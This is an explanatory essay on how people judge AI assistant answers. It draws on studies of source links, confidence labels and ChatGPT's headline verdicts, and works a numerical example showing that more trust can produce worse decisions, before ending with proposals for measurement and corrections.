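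A summary also gives people less reason to leave the page. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a field experiment in which clicks on ordinary search results fell by 39.8% when Google showed an AI summary, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The experiment suggests that the summaries themselves caused most of the gap in clicks that Pew found.

Many answers mention evidence without linking to it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. Among answers with checkable content, 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when people shared or donated their conversations, so the true gap could be smaller. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026)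 examined 1,517 references in nine assistants and reported that they often serve as "static decorations".

Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers in Biswas and Lin's data. That share is higher than Ding and colleagues' experiment might suggest, but it excludes conversations that ended with the answer. Also, asking a chatbot "are you sure?" only returns the question to the system that may have got it wrong. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes a study in which almost nobody asked the chatbot for evidence and users often settled for a familiar website name.

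If a familiar name is enough to make readers trust an AI answer, a link to a respected outlet can make a wrong answer more believable. The publishers' survey that Reeves reports is consistent with this, but it did not test whether the answers were right.

### What people make of stated confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these contain some information about whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches the user. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%.

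Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also much more confident in an answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am not sure", which helps if the wording matches the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the two matched, and people's judgments of the answers improved.

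Their decisions didn't. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they were no more accurate in the cases where wording and confidence matched. Most knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no better answer and can't look one up. (The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, so the exact scores are out of date.)

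Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels on a larger scale. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high.

People rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence rating, answers marked as high confidence got 3.77 and those marked as low confidence got 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence ratings without regard to whether the answers were right, yet they affected people's judgments as much as correctness did, with a difference of 0.15 points in each case.

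The type of indicator stopped mattering once people learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence rating, trust fell by 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. It fell further when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that assistants should be conservative about claiming confidence. This makes sense for answers about drug doses, but an assistant that hedged every answer would not help users decide which ones to check.

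People also interpret confidence ratings differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the assistant had already checked the answer, so even an accurate rating could lead her to check less.

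More detailed displays can have the same effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Highlighting uncertain words in the AI's answers made people agree with it more. Showing uncertainty for each step of its reasoning led them to search the web and open links less. No display reliably improved their accuracy.

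One possible reason is that a detailed display suggests someone has already checked the answer. Another problem with word-level highlighting is that a word's probability reflects how predictable the word was, so a false statement can still consist of high-probability words. Simple phrases may work better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the more impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

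### ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines

An assistant can also judge other people's content. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people rated 21 political headlines for accuracy from 0 to 10. Each headline came with a random level of likes, shares and comments, which had no detectable effect. One group also saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate", and their ratings followed the verdicts closely.

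The size of that effect is uncertain because the main comparison is between different headlines, and those that ChatGPT called accurate may have been more believable anyway. The result for likes is more reliable because the researchers assigned likes at random, though likes may matter more when they come from friends.

The claim that AI outranks institutions is even weaker. A third group saw labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies the political leaning of news coverage, and these raised average accuracy ratings more than ChatGPT's verdicts did. Conservatives responded less to the GroundNews labels, while ChatGPT's effect was similar across political groups. But the GroundNews labels describe political leaning, not whether a story is true, so they didn't compete with ChatGPT's verdicts.

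Hoq and colleagues measured how far the ratings moved, but not whether people got better at telling true headlines from false ones. Whether a persuasive verdict from ChatGPT helps or harms people depends on whether it is correct.

### How more trust can lead to worse decisions

An invented example shows why a higher trust score is a poor goal. Users make a right decision when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. Suppose that users of an assistant accept 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If the company adds links, these rates rise to 98% and 90%. If it instead adds a good warning system, they fall to 90% and 50%.

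| Per 1,000 questions | Neither | Links | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant 90% accurate** | | | |
| Answers accepted | 935 | 972 | 860 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Right decisions | 875 | 892 | 860 |
| **Assistant 60% accurate** | | | |
| Answers accepted | 890 | 948 | 740 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 320 | 360 | 200 |
| Right decisions | 650 | 628 | 740 |

When answers include source links, people accept more of them from both the more accurate and the less accurate assistant, so a survey would probably record more trust. They also accept more wrong answers from both. Yet the number of right decisions rises with the more accurate assistant and falls with the less accurate one.

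To find where the effect changes direction, let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *r* the rise in acceptance of right answers and *w* the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. Then

change in right decisions = *a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *w*,

which is positive only if *a* is greater than *w* ÷ (*r* + *w*). Here that is 10 ÷ 13, or about 77%. The links therefore help users of an assistant that is right more than 77% of the time, even though they make those users worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. (Discernment falls from 15 points to 8.) The gain comes entirely from accepting more answers from a source that is usually right.

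This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the links help only when *a* × *r* is greater than *k* × (1 − *a*) × *w*. For the 90% accurate assistant, *k* must be below 2.7 for the links to help. *k* may be that low for film recommendations but not for drug doses.

The warnings make people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they would look like a failure in a trust survey. They add 90 right decisions when the assistant is 60% accurate. When it is 90% accurate, people accept 30 fewer wrong answers but reject 45 more right ones, so the warnings are worthwhile only if *k* is above 1.5. A company therefore needs to know how often its assistant is wrong on the questions people ask, and how much those errors matter, before it can choose between links and warnings.

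### What to measure and what to offer

The basic measurements are how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, measured separately. Both should be based on what people do with an answer, because how much people say they trust an answer can differ from how much they rely on it. Collecting this data takes a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in how often people accept wrong answers, a company would need about 200 wrong answers for each version of its interface, each judged by a different person. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, someone would have to fact-check about 2,000 answers per version to find them.

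Planting known errors would be cheaper, but volunteers would have to know that some answers will be false, which could make them warier than ordinary users. Conversation records are cheaper still, but they don't show whether someone checked an answer elsewhere.

Links should lead to the passage that supports each claim, as Aral and colleagues recommend. They cite an audit in which about 30% of even a top system's claims had no support in its sources. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who verified sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI, though they still relied on it too much. Their own interviewees wanted to see the exact excerpt so they wouldn't have to search a whole page.

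Users of *PaperTrail* liked the idea but found the interface cluttered and harder to use. The direct benefit is also limited if few people check the answers. In the example, if users checked 10% of wrong answers and rejected every one they checked, acceptance of wrong answers would fall only from 80% to 72%. Most of the benefit would have to come from the company doing the same check itself and removing unsupported claims before anyone reads them. That would take computing time, delay the answers, and remove some true statements for which the system couldn't find a source.

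People also need ground-truth feedback, since without it they may not notice even an assistant that is always wrong. Warren and colleagues' results give a rough idea of what feedback would do to trust. If one item of feedback raises trust by 0.45 points after a right answer and lowers it by 1.42 after a wrong one, the average change is

0.45 × *a* − 1.42 × (1 − *a*).

The expected change in trust after feedback on one answer is about +0.26 for an assistant that is 90% accurate and −0.30 for one that is 60% accurate, and it is zero at 76% accuracy. So feedback on a representative sample of answers should raise trust in a good assistant and lower it in a poor one. Feedback on errors alone would lower trust in both. These figures come from people who saw one answer from an unfamiliar chatbot, and someone who has used an assistant for a year would presumably react less to each result.

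The company often can't find out which answers were right, but it could publish the results of regular spot checks by subject. Someone asking about medication would then see how often the assistant had been wrong on that subject. This would require expert reviewers, and users still couldn't tell from a figure for a whole subject which answers to doubt.

There is little direct evidence on visible corrections, in which the assistant later tells people that an answer they received was wrong. Their main advantage is that they reach the person who may be acting on the error. But judging by Warren and colleagues' results, they would reduce trust, especially if the original answer had sounded confident. That gives companies a commercial reason to correct errors silently.

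A correction should identify which answers were affected and why, because a general apology could restore trust that the assistant doesn't deserve. Explanations had that effect in Dzindolet and colleagues' studies. Users' objections are an easy place to look for errors, although some objections will be wrong.

To send corrections, a company has to record who received which answer, which some users won't want. It also has to decide which errors justify interrupting someone, because people who receive many trivial corrections may start to ignore them, as they do with false alarms. A wrong drug dose justifies a message the next day, but a wrong film release date probably doesn't.
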